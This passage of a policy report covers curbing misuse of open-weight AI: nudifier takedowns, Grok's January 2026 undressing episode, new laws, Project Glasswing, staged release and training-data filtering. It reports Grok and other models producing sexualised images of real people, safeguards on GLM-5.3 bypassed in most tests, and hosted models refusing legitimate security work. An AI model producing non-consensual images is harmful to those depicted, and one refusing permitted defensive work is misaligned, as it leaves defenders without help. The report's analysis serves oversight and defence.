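Relatively few people supplied most of the models. Of the 2,804 uploaders, 1,397 had shared only one each, so the other 1,407 had shared about 33,000, or 96% of the total. One user had shared 975. Banning repeat uploaders could have removed most of the supply, at least until they opened new accounts.

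Deleting an add-on is less final than deleting a large language model, because making another takes only a small set of photographs and a good home computer. But most people who download add-ons have probably never made one, so a deletion could still stop them.

Civitai's ban on photorealistic depictions of children seemed to work. The site reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child abuse images, and it removed five to ten models a month. Hawkins and colleagues found no models on the site designed to produce photorealistic images of minors.

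### Payment companies and Civitai

Add-ons on Civitai were usually free to download, but the site needed card payments to make money. This gave payment companies power over files they did not handle.

Civitai first tried milder measures. It stopped users from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Civitai still lost its card processor. Card payments were due to stop on May 23, 2025, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*.

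The day before, Civitai announced that it would remove every model and image depicting a real person, including those that were not sexual. *Policy Update* (2025), a copy of the notice, describes the removal as a requirement for continuing talks with "specialist payment partners". 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company also cited new laws in the United States and Europe. Payment pressure probably determined the timing, since Civitai had to finish that week, according to the notice.

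404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that a competitor, Tensor.Art, soon followed by "temporarily" restricting pornographic models and models of celebrities, also because of payment companies.

Civitai deleted at least 50,000 AI models of real people. Users had organised to save them during the notice period, and 404 Media found more than 5,000 on Hugging Face. Others may have survived on private drives or other sites, but the ban removed many models from the place where most people looked for them.

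The surviving copies were also harder to find because uploaders gave them generic names, so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not find them. Users had to know about a separate index that matched the old Civitai pages to the new copies. Closing that index might therefore have deterred casual users more than deleting individual copies.

### What Hugging Face did next

Hugging Face could have found exact copies easily, because researchers at the University of Zurich had a list of the deleted models' hashes. 404 Media asked the company several times whether it would moderate the models but got no reply.

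Hugging Face's rules were also unclear. Hawkins and colleagues quote a policy against content "published without the explicit consent of the people represented", which would cover almost all of these models, but 404 Media found nothing in the policy that explicitly prohibited models of real people. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* noted that the company's executives had called nonconsensual deepfake pornography a "massively harmful practice" the year before.

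No public count appears to show how many of the 5,000 models Hugging Face later removed, or how often people downloaded them.

A year later, Hugging Face had a related problem with tools that run in a browser. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) tested the models behind the image editors that the site ranked highest in June. Seven of the nine models undressed the woman in an AI-generated test picture. The test was small, but it covered some of the easiest tools to find on the site, and Hugging Face could have switched them off without recovering any files.

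By August, AI Forensics had built a prototype that automatically tested Hugging Face's apps for this capability. Hugging Face could presumably do the same before an app goes public, and testing with a picture of a fictional person would avoid creating a new victim. In a letter that the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) published on July 30, Senator Maggie Hassan asked the company what review it had applied to such tools.

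Payment companies had less influence over Hugging Face, probably because it does not rely on selling image generation to individuals as Civitai did.

### Lawsuits, advertisements and app stores

In August 2024 San Francisco's City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of several nudifier websites under California's unfair competition law. The city later extended the case to 22 nudifiers. Chiu told Indicator, a publication about digital deception, that the city had served eight defendants, settled with two and expected to win against at least three others because they had not responded. Eleven of the original sites had shut down, "at least in California".

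That qualification matters because an operator can block visitors from California and stay open to everyone else. The city also could not easily collect a penalty from a foreign company that ignored the case. Still, the eleven closures appear to be more than any other lawsuit against these tools has achieved.

Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind an app called CrushAI in June 2025 to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. But other advertisers kept getting through Meta's checks. Indicator found at least 9,156 advertisements for 11 nudifiers on Meta's platforms in the months after September 10. In December 2026 Mantzarlis again found Meta running advertisements for the platform behind one of the ten largest nudifier websites.

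Better screening of advertisements would help, but most visitors arrive in other ways. In the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's data on ten leading sites, display advertisements accounted for 2.7% of visits and social media for 3.6%. Search engines accounted for 25%, and 52% of visits came directly, from people who already had the address. The figures may understate the influence of advertisements, since some of these people may first have seen one. They still suggest that removing the sites from search results would affect far more visits than removing advertisements.

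Apple and Google can remove an app from their stores for everyone, though the results have not lasted. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue easily found nudifiers in both stores in March 2026, but the same searches no longer returned them in June. Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026) mentions a separate test in which researchers posing as 13-year-olds downloaded 135 such apps from the two stores. It also describes a network of more than 400 apps and domains disguised as everyday tools, such as pet photo editors. Apple removed 19 of the apps.

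Reviewers who judge an app by its name and description can miss disguised apps. Testing what the app does would catch more of them, but an operator may wait until after the review to switch on the forbidden function. Indicator also reports that Google deleted three apps only after Indicator journalists pointed them out.

### Grok in January 2026

The largest known episode began in late December 2025, when users of the social network X asked Grok, a mainstream chatbot built by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress women in photographs that the women had posted. Grok posted the altered pictures in public replies.

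AI Forensics analysed tens of thousands of Grok-generated images. The Independent's *‘Abusive’ AI undressing trend is taking over X* (2026) reports that more than half showed adults or children with clothing digitally removed. Many showed people in bikinis or underwear rather than fully nude. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in eleven days.

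On January 9, xAI limited Grok's image generation on X to paying users. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on January 10 and 11, and the Philippines soon did too. On January 14, xAI added safeguards against undressing real people. All three countries restored access by early February, after xAI promised better safeguards.

Requests then fell sharply. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found over 428,000 posts between November 2025 and April 1, 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothing or appearance. Roughly 380,000 came from November through January, about 33,000 in February, and 15,000 in March. News coverage had also faded by then, so the safeguards may not explain the whole decline. But the institute noted that Grok appeared to have stopped fulfilling these requests.

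Grok still produced sexualised images outside its public replies. Reuters reporters submitted photographs of themselves and colleagues soon after the January 14 change, and the chatbot produced such images for 45 of 55 requests. In late January it did so for 29 of 43. The restrictions had therefore reduced the public display of these images much more than Grok's ability to make them.

Old images also stayed online. In late March, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue could still find some from December on X. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that WIRED found more on Grok's own website. Those images disappeared shortly after journalists asked about them. xAI controlled both the model and the website, so it could have searched for them without waiting for a complaint.

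### Laws on making, sharing and supplying

A law can punish the person who makes an image, the person who shares it, or the company that supplies the tool. The United States, Britain and the EU each started with a different one of these targets.

| | Making an image of an adult | Sharing it | Supplying the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | No general federal offence; some states have their own | A federal crime since May 2025; since May 2026 platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request | No general federal ban; states and cities use their own laws |
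| United Kingdom | A crime in England and Wales since February 2026, as is asking someone else to make one | A crime in England and Wales since January 2024; a new rule requires removal within 48 hours | Ministers promised an offence through the Crime and Policing Bill, now an Act |
| European Union | Mostly left to national law | Member states must criminalise it by June 2027; no fixed deadline for removal | Banned since December 2, 2026 |

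Rules on sharing these images help after the harm has begun. The US federal Take It Down Act requires platforms to act on a victim's request, so the victim first has to discover the image. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) criticises EU rules for also relying on victims. It also points out that the EU's strictest duties apply to the largest platforms, while most of the images are on small sites, often outside Europe.

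Search engines may also keep traces of an image after it is removed or of a site after it closes. Shultz and colleagues searched for members of the European Parliament and found that 26 still had search records from domains that had gone offline. They recommend that search engines drop every result for a domain after the authorities seize it.

A ban on making images applies before anyone shares them, but the police rarely know that an image exists until then. The British offence of asking for an image is much more useful against people who use commercial tools, whose operators may keep payment records and uploaded photographs, than against people who run a model at home.

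The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) forbids companies from offering an AI system that makes realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of the person in sexual activity, without explicit consent. A separate provision covers child abuse material. The ban applies if making such images is the system's purpose, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards.

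The second condition covers general chatbots as well as nudifiers. But the regulation excludes partial nudity that does not reveal intimate parts, so the ban would not have covered many of Grok's bikini pictures.

The ban was harder to apply to open-weight models. Before the law passed, AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies automated systems, warned that the ban could restrict open-source AI too much. The final text requires only corrective measures that are reasonable given how a developer released the system, with open-source releases as an example. Koever (2026), in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*, explains that someone who removes a model's safeguards becomes responsible for the modified model, which counts as a new system.

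This protects the original developer but leaves the authorities to find whoever modified the model, who is often anonymous. It is also unclear whether an add-on counts as an AI system, since it cannot make an image without a base model and other software. Shultz and colleagues want the rules to cover the misuse of open-weight models more fully. The ban on use does not apply to people acting in a private capacity, because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes them.

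### The first days of the EU ban

Mantzarlis and a colleague tested the ten largest sites with a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. None rejected the picture because of its content. Eight started to undress the woman without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. The main safeguard was a box or pop-up where users confirmed that they had consent.

The test does not quite prove that the sites broke the law, because the picture showed nobody real. An operator could claim that its system would have recognised and refused a picture of a real person. Mantzarlis suggests that regulators either inspect how the sites process photographs or get legal protection to test the sites with pictures that volunteers donate. The consent box looks inadequate in any case, since the regulation's introduction calls for reliable proof that the person depicted agreed.

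National authorities enforce the ban, with fines of up to €35 million. Germany gave the task to its telecoms regulator, and Koever reports that the regulator received more than 40 new staff positions for its AI duties. Bot Mutiny, citing WIRED, reports that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had not appointed an authority. Grüne (2026), a press release from Austria's Green party, compares an unenforced ban to a speed limit without speed cameras.

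Only two of the ten sites had a registration or other connection in the EU, so fines may not worry the rest. Regulators could instead pressure companies the sites depend on. Mantzarlis found that the sites still used services from mainstream companies, including Google and the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare. A site that lost these services might survive by switching to other providers, but its operator would lose money and visitors if it had to move repeatedly.

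Payment companies may be less effective against these sites than they were against Civitai. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found familiar card logos on many of the sites, but when it examined 28 closely, it found card payments passing through cryptocurrency intermediaries, so a bank might not recognise what its customer was buying. Some sites also accept a currency that users can buy through Apple's and Google's app stores, which gives those companies another way to intervene.

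British internet providers could block the sites, as they have blocked pirate film sites. On April 1, 2026, 163 of the 181 sites were still accessible from Britain. The studies of blocking pirate film sites suggest that blocking most of the sites at once would work better than blocking a few at a time.

### Users and companies with something else to choose

Most people who use an image generator lose little if it won't make nude images of real people. Large companies can therefore support a restriction without giving up their main business. OpenAI and Google already try to block such requests, though Koever notes that users can get around the blocks. The operator of a dedicated nudifier has no other product to sell, and so is more like the owner of an asbestos mine than like DuPont, which could sell substitutes for CFCs.

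Users who mainly want pornography might accept images of consenting adults or fictional people instead. But the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many requests were about control and humiliation, and no lawful image would satisfy someone who wants to degrade a particular woman.

### Whether use has fallen

Nobody appears to have published a reliable before-and-after comparison of how many people use these tools or how many become victims. The available traffic figures cover different sites. *‘Nudify’ apps that use AI to undress women in photos are soaring* (Murphy, 2023) reports the earliest figure, which comes from the analysis company Graphika.

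| Period | Sites counted | Traffic per month | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 34 providers | 24 million visitors | Graphika, in Murphy |
| October 2025 | Ten leading sites | Over 10 million visits | Indicator |
| December 2025 to February 2026 | Ten leading sites | About 54 million visits | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
| December 2025 to March 2026 | 181 sites | About 40 million visitors | Institute for Strategic Dialogue |
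| October 2026 | Ten most-visited sites | Over 38 million visits | Mantzarlis |

The websites still had a very large audience after two years of lawsuits, removals and payment pressure. Traffic to the top ten was almost four times Indicator's figure for October 2025, a year earlier, but nearly 30% below the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's figure for last winter. Neither comparison is sound, because the lists differ and the institute also counted general image editors and face-swapping tools that people could misuse.

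Two studies provide starting points for measuring harm, but neither has a matching later figure. Hawkins and colleagues cite a survey in which 13% of British teenagers had experienced a sexually explicit deepfake. Shultz and colleagues linked 50 members of the European Parliament, 46 of them women, to deepfake pornography. For 22 of the 50, the link was a page that advertised a nudifier next to the politician's biography or portrait, and only eight appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Complaints would be hard to interpret even if platforms published them, because the new 48-hour rules give victims more reason to report.

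Researchers could get better evidence from the EU ban by tracking the ten largest sites and any replacements, and comparing visits from the EU with visits from countries without a ban. In October 2026 the ten sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU, about 17% of their worldwide total. VPNs would hide some European users, and the comparison would miss people who switched to a model on their own computer.

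## Limiting the harm when copies cannot be recalled

When nobody can recall a model, people can still make its dangerous capabilities less damaging, for example by fixing the software it could help attack. Developers can also build and release later models in ways that are easier to limit, but this does nothing about copies already in circulation.

### Adapting to a capability

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes five steps from a new capability to serious damage: a developer creates the capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes some initial harm, and wider damage follows. Adaptation means trying to reduce the damage from a capability that has spread, rather than trying to undo the spread through rollback.

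Bernardi and colleagues distinguish three kinds of adaptation. Avoidance makes a dangerous use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage if it succeeds. Suppose criminals use a model to write emails that trick a weapons maker's staff into revealing their passwords. The company could keep staff contact details private (avoidance), let very few employees open sensitive files (defence), and store false documents among the real ones so that a buyer could not trust the stolen files (remedy).

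These adaptation measures work no matter which model the criminals used or how they got it. They also have little effect on most harmless users, whereas removing a model's knowledge of virology would hinder medical researchers as well as terrorists. But they shift the cost to other people. A hospital may have to pay for better security because somebody else chose to publish a model.

### The adaptation buffer

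Adaptation takes time. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Toner calls the time available an adaptation buffer. The buffer starts when a dangerous capability appears in a leading model, or when people can clearly see it coming, and ends when the capability is widely available.

Toner argues that using this time well is more realistic than trying to permanently stop a capability from spreading. The cost of reaching any fixed level of capability falls quickly, so a permanent restriction would have to cover more and more people. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year, so that inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone who owned enough soil. Real nuclear weapons do need enriched uranium, but the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points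 out that controlling them has still taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation.

Developers and governments can lengthen a buffer by delaying wide availability, and researchers can do so by detecting the capability earlier. Toner supports modest delays, such as keeping the newest models private for a while. By the same reasoning, an incomplete takedown or a temporary suspension may be worthwhile if defenders use the extra months.

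Toner admits that the buffer may be too short. Someone could discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, or several new threats could arrive at once. For hacking, AISI treats the four to seven months that open models lag behind closed ones as the time defenders have to prepare.

### Project Glasswing's head start

Anthropic tried to create and use a buffer in April 2026. It had found that its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was better at discovering and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled people. On April 7, Anthropic (2026) announced that it would share the model through Project Glasswing so that members, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, could look for flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool.

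| Date in 2026 | What became available | To whom |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations |
| June 2 | Claude Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations |
| June 9 | Claude Fable 5, a comparable model | The public, with filters against hacking |
| August 14 | GLM-5.3's most sensitive hacking features | Vetted security partners |
| August 28 | GLM-5.3's weights | Anyone |

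Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) is the source for the second group of organisations, and Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026) is the source for the date of the GLM-5.3 weights. If those weights ended the buffer, it lasted 143 days.

In Anthropic's analysis *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) say that models similar to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. But Epoch AI's estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag would put GLM-5.3 level with closed models from shortly before Mythos Preview, so the buffer may have lasted somewhat longer. Running GLM-5.3 also takes more than 200 GB of memory, which rules out most home computers.

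By May 22 the organisations had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, much faster than anyone could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explained that progress now depended on how quickly people could verify, disclose and patch them.

Fixes to open-source software came slowly. The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public record in November, but only 217 were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and only 15 fixes since September, so the record showed roughly 200 fixes when GLM-5.3's weights came out. Some findings were also doubtful. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about it.

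These numbers leave out an important part of the programme, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix flaws in their own software without listing them in Anthropic's record (Cornelißen, 2026, *Glasswing*). Glasswing therefore probably helped large companies with paid security teams much more than open-source projects, many of which rely on volunteers. In October Anthropic merged the programme with another into three tiers of access. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that experts still considered repairs the bottleneck.

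By October 6, the slow repairs had not led to a known disaster. Blanco cites the AI researcher Nathan Lambert's observation that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by then. This is mildly reassuring, but the weights had been public for less than six weeks, and attackers have little reason to reveal which model they used.

### The PHP patches

Defenders sometimes have only days to respond. On October 21, 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026) reports that security researchers found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models.

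Word of PHP2Shell leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would strike before the fixes were in place. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By October 26, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026) reported no mass exploitation.

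A fix can help attackers by showing them where the flaw was, as it did when GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox. Website owners therefore have to install fixes quickly, and an extra month before the fix exists does little for an owner who takes a year to install it.

### Why biology takes longer

Once someone has written a software fix, copying it costs almost nothing, and it can reach millions of machines within days. Some equipment is harder to update, such as power station control systems that run for decades and operators can't easily switch off. But defences against a new biological virus nearly always take longer, because people have to manufacture, transport and use physical products.

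| | Software | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Agreements to prosecute attackers abroad; better detection of break-ins | Checks on orders for DNA |
| Defence | Fixes that users install over the internet | Vaccines; stockpiles of masks and other protective equipment |
| Remedy | Backup systems; plans for fast repairs | Early detection of outbreaks; treatments that factories can produce quickly |

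The first Covid-19 vaccines took about eleven months from the publication of the virus's genome to authorisation. That was exceptionally fast, yet more than twice the 143 days between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3, and many countries waited much longer for doses. Toner therefore recommends work that can begin before anyone knows which virus to expect, such as developing antiviral drugs that work against many viruses. Toner isn't a biosecurity expert and offers these ideas only as a sketch.

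Screening DNA orders could start sooner than a new vaccine could be ready, since many laboratories buy DNA from companies that can check both the sequence and the customer. Screening works only if most of these companies take part, because a malicious customer can go to one that doesn't check. Toner cites the screening rules in President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025.

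Toner believed the buffer had already begun for models that help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said its models were "on the cusp" of doing so. If vaccines and screening take years, defenders need to start before an open-weight model reaches the same level.

### Releasing later models in stages

A developer that hasn't yet published its weights can release the model in stages, giving defenders time to prepare. *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, from Thinking Machines, an American AI company that publishes open-weight models, describes such a process. Vetted defenders first use the hosted model to find and repair weaknesses. Some of them also fine-tune it on the company's servers, and safety researchers examine its inner workings. The public then gets a hosted version while the company watches for misuse. The company publishes the weights only if the evidence from these stages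 supports doing so.

Each stage helps defenders prepare but also lets more people misuse the model, so the developer has to decide when the benefit is worth the risk. Thinking Machines admits it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each step. It also sells a service for fine-tuning models on its servers, which gives it a commercial reason to favour the middle stages.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company said it would delay releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai also published a list of 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, said he knew of no Chinese developer that had publicly delayed weights for safety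 reasons before.

Two weeks was far too short for most repairs, since open-source developers had fixed only about 200 of the flaws in Anthropic's record in almost five months. The delay doesn't seem to have produced strong safeguards either. Fasano and colleagues got past them with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the weights are public, so others can repeat the tests.

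A developer could also stop before the last stage and give the weights only to verified users for approved purposes. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) suggests this for some future models and compares it to restricted access to medical databases. But one careless or dishonest recipient is enough to defeat the restriction, and Meta's similar restriction on LLaMA did not prevent a leak.

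### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Anyone who holds a model's weights can remove safeguards that the developer added after training. A more durable approach is to filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model doesn't learn it.

The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on an ordinary laptop. They trained some on unfiltered data and others on data from which automatic filters had removed text that might teach the model about biological threats.

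The researchers then tried to restore the missing knowledge by training the filtered models on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over as many as 10,000 steps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* reports that filtering could be more than ten times as effective against this kind of retraining as defences added after training. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated tasks.

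*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that filtering also took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although the filters threw out many harmless documents too.

The biggest limit is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user gives it later, for example by pasting in a document or connecting it to a search tool. Filtering therefore protects more against a novice who relies on the model for knowledge than against someone who already has the relevant papers and wants help understanding them.

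Someone with enough data and computing power could also keep training beyond the limit the researchers tested. The results come from small models and tests of knowledge, which are only a rough guide to whether a model could help someone do harm. Larger models may learn more from the dangerous documents a filter misses, or work out some of the missing knowledge from harmless ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* also cites a study that found one form of filtering ineffective for OpenAI's gpt-oss.

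Filtering seems to work best when a capability depends on a whole field of specialised knowledge. Thinking Machines suggests that much of the dangerous knowledge in biology comes from specific experimental results, which a model can't easily work out by reasoning. Hacking is harder to separate because it uses the same skills as ordinary programming and defence. Filtering and defences therefore complement each other to some extent. Filtering looks most promising for biology, where vaccines and other defences are slow, and least promising for hacking, where people can at least install fixes quickly.

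### Weights that need a key or expire

Some researchers hope to publish weights that people could download but not freely use. The developer would encrypt them, and a chip would decrypt and run them only with the developer's permission. If each permission lasted a month, the developer could effectively recall the model by refusing to renew permission.

Users could easily remove an expiry date enforced only in software, because they control the computer. The chip would have to enforce it by keeping the key and the decrypted weights where even the chip's owner could not read them, so the model would run only on chips that can do this. If one person extracted the decrypted weights, they could share a copy that never expires.

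*Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI* (OpenAI, 2024) proposed keeping weights encrypted until they reach approved chips, in order to protect them from theft. This is easier than restricting the use of publicly released weights, because the developer or its cloud company controls the building and the machines. After a public release, the people the encryption was meant to stop would control the chips.

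*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls these methods promising but says nobody has demonstrated them at the scale of a leading model. No published test appears to show that locked or expiring weights can withstand determined users. Other researchers have tried to make weights resist harmful retraining without a lock, but *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* concludes that enough retraining can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic goal is to make such retraining expensive.

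Researchers have also trained models so that certain capabilities sit in separate parts, which the developer can leave out of the published version. The developer then has no key to guard, because users never receive the dangerous part. So far this method has worked only in small models.

### The case for openness

Locks and permissions would also remove some of the main reasons to publish weights. AISI points out that open weights give users a dependable base that no provider can change or withdraw, which users of Claude Fable 5 lacked in June 2026. A model that expires unless its developer renews it does not give users that base.

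Open weights also help safety research, because researchers can use them to study what happens inside a model, while users of a hosted model usually see only its answers. Thinking Machines notes that researchers learned how shallow many models' refusals are only because they could study open weights. AISI relies on open-weight models for some of its work.

Open weights also increase competition. A small company can adapt a strong model without training one, and customers can choose between several companies that run it. The size of the economic benefit is uncertain. *Beyond the Binary* found few studies of open-weight models and relied on comparisons with open-source software, which, by one study's estimate, will contribute about 2.2% of countries' economic output in the long run.

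Perhaps the strongest argument is that defenders need capable models as well. Anthropic chose about 200 organisations for Project Glasswing, which left out nearly every hospital, school and small software project. Even when an organisation has access to a hosted model, the model may refuse legitimate security work. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to deal with a security breach after American models declined to help. The team that won the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, fine-tuned a model to find and fix flaws.

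Publishing weights therefore ends the buffer by giving attackers access, but it also equips defenders who had no access during that period. Whether this makes people safer depends on how quickly those defenders can act. The experience with Glasswing suggests that another tool for finding flaws helps little if nobody has time to repair them. Many of the other benefits of publication would survive a delay of a few months, although researchers and small companies would lose something in the meantime.

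### What open-weight developers now propose

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which Z.ai and Concordia AI published in November 2026, tries to weigh these benefits against the risks. It sorts models into three zones before release.

| Zone | Risk | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Acceptable, even if people modify the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | Tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, host the model, or limit access to vetted users |
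| Red | Unacceptable | Suspend or postpone the release |

Developers deciding whether to publish a model have to consider how people might use it, who could misuse it, and what a skilled attacker could make it do after removing its safeguards. They then compare the danger with society's capacity to withstand and recover from the harm. An unchanged model's rating could therefore move from yellow to green because people had repaired the software it could attack.

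The principle is sensible, but the framework gives no numbers for resilience and relies on developers' overall judgement, so a developer that wants to publish can judge generously. Resilience also varies between countries, while weights published in one country soon reach every other. The framework presents GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release, although one of the framework's two authors made the model and the delay lasted only two weeks.

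The framework also recommends comparing a new model with those already available. If people can already download an equally dangerous model, another release may add little risk. Thinking Machines used this reasoning when it published its Inkling models, after outside testing and its own attempts to remove the safeguards revealed no substantial new danger. The argument is reasonable for any one release, but every release raises the baseline for the next. Because many small increases in risk can add up, the framework recommends that developers periodically review the total.

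After a model's weights are out, a developer may discover that it belongs in the red zone. Under the framework, the response must then come from the wider ecosystem, including hosting sites, companies that run the model and people who defend against its misuse. The framework does not specify who should pay for that work.
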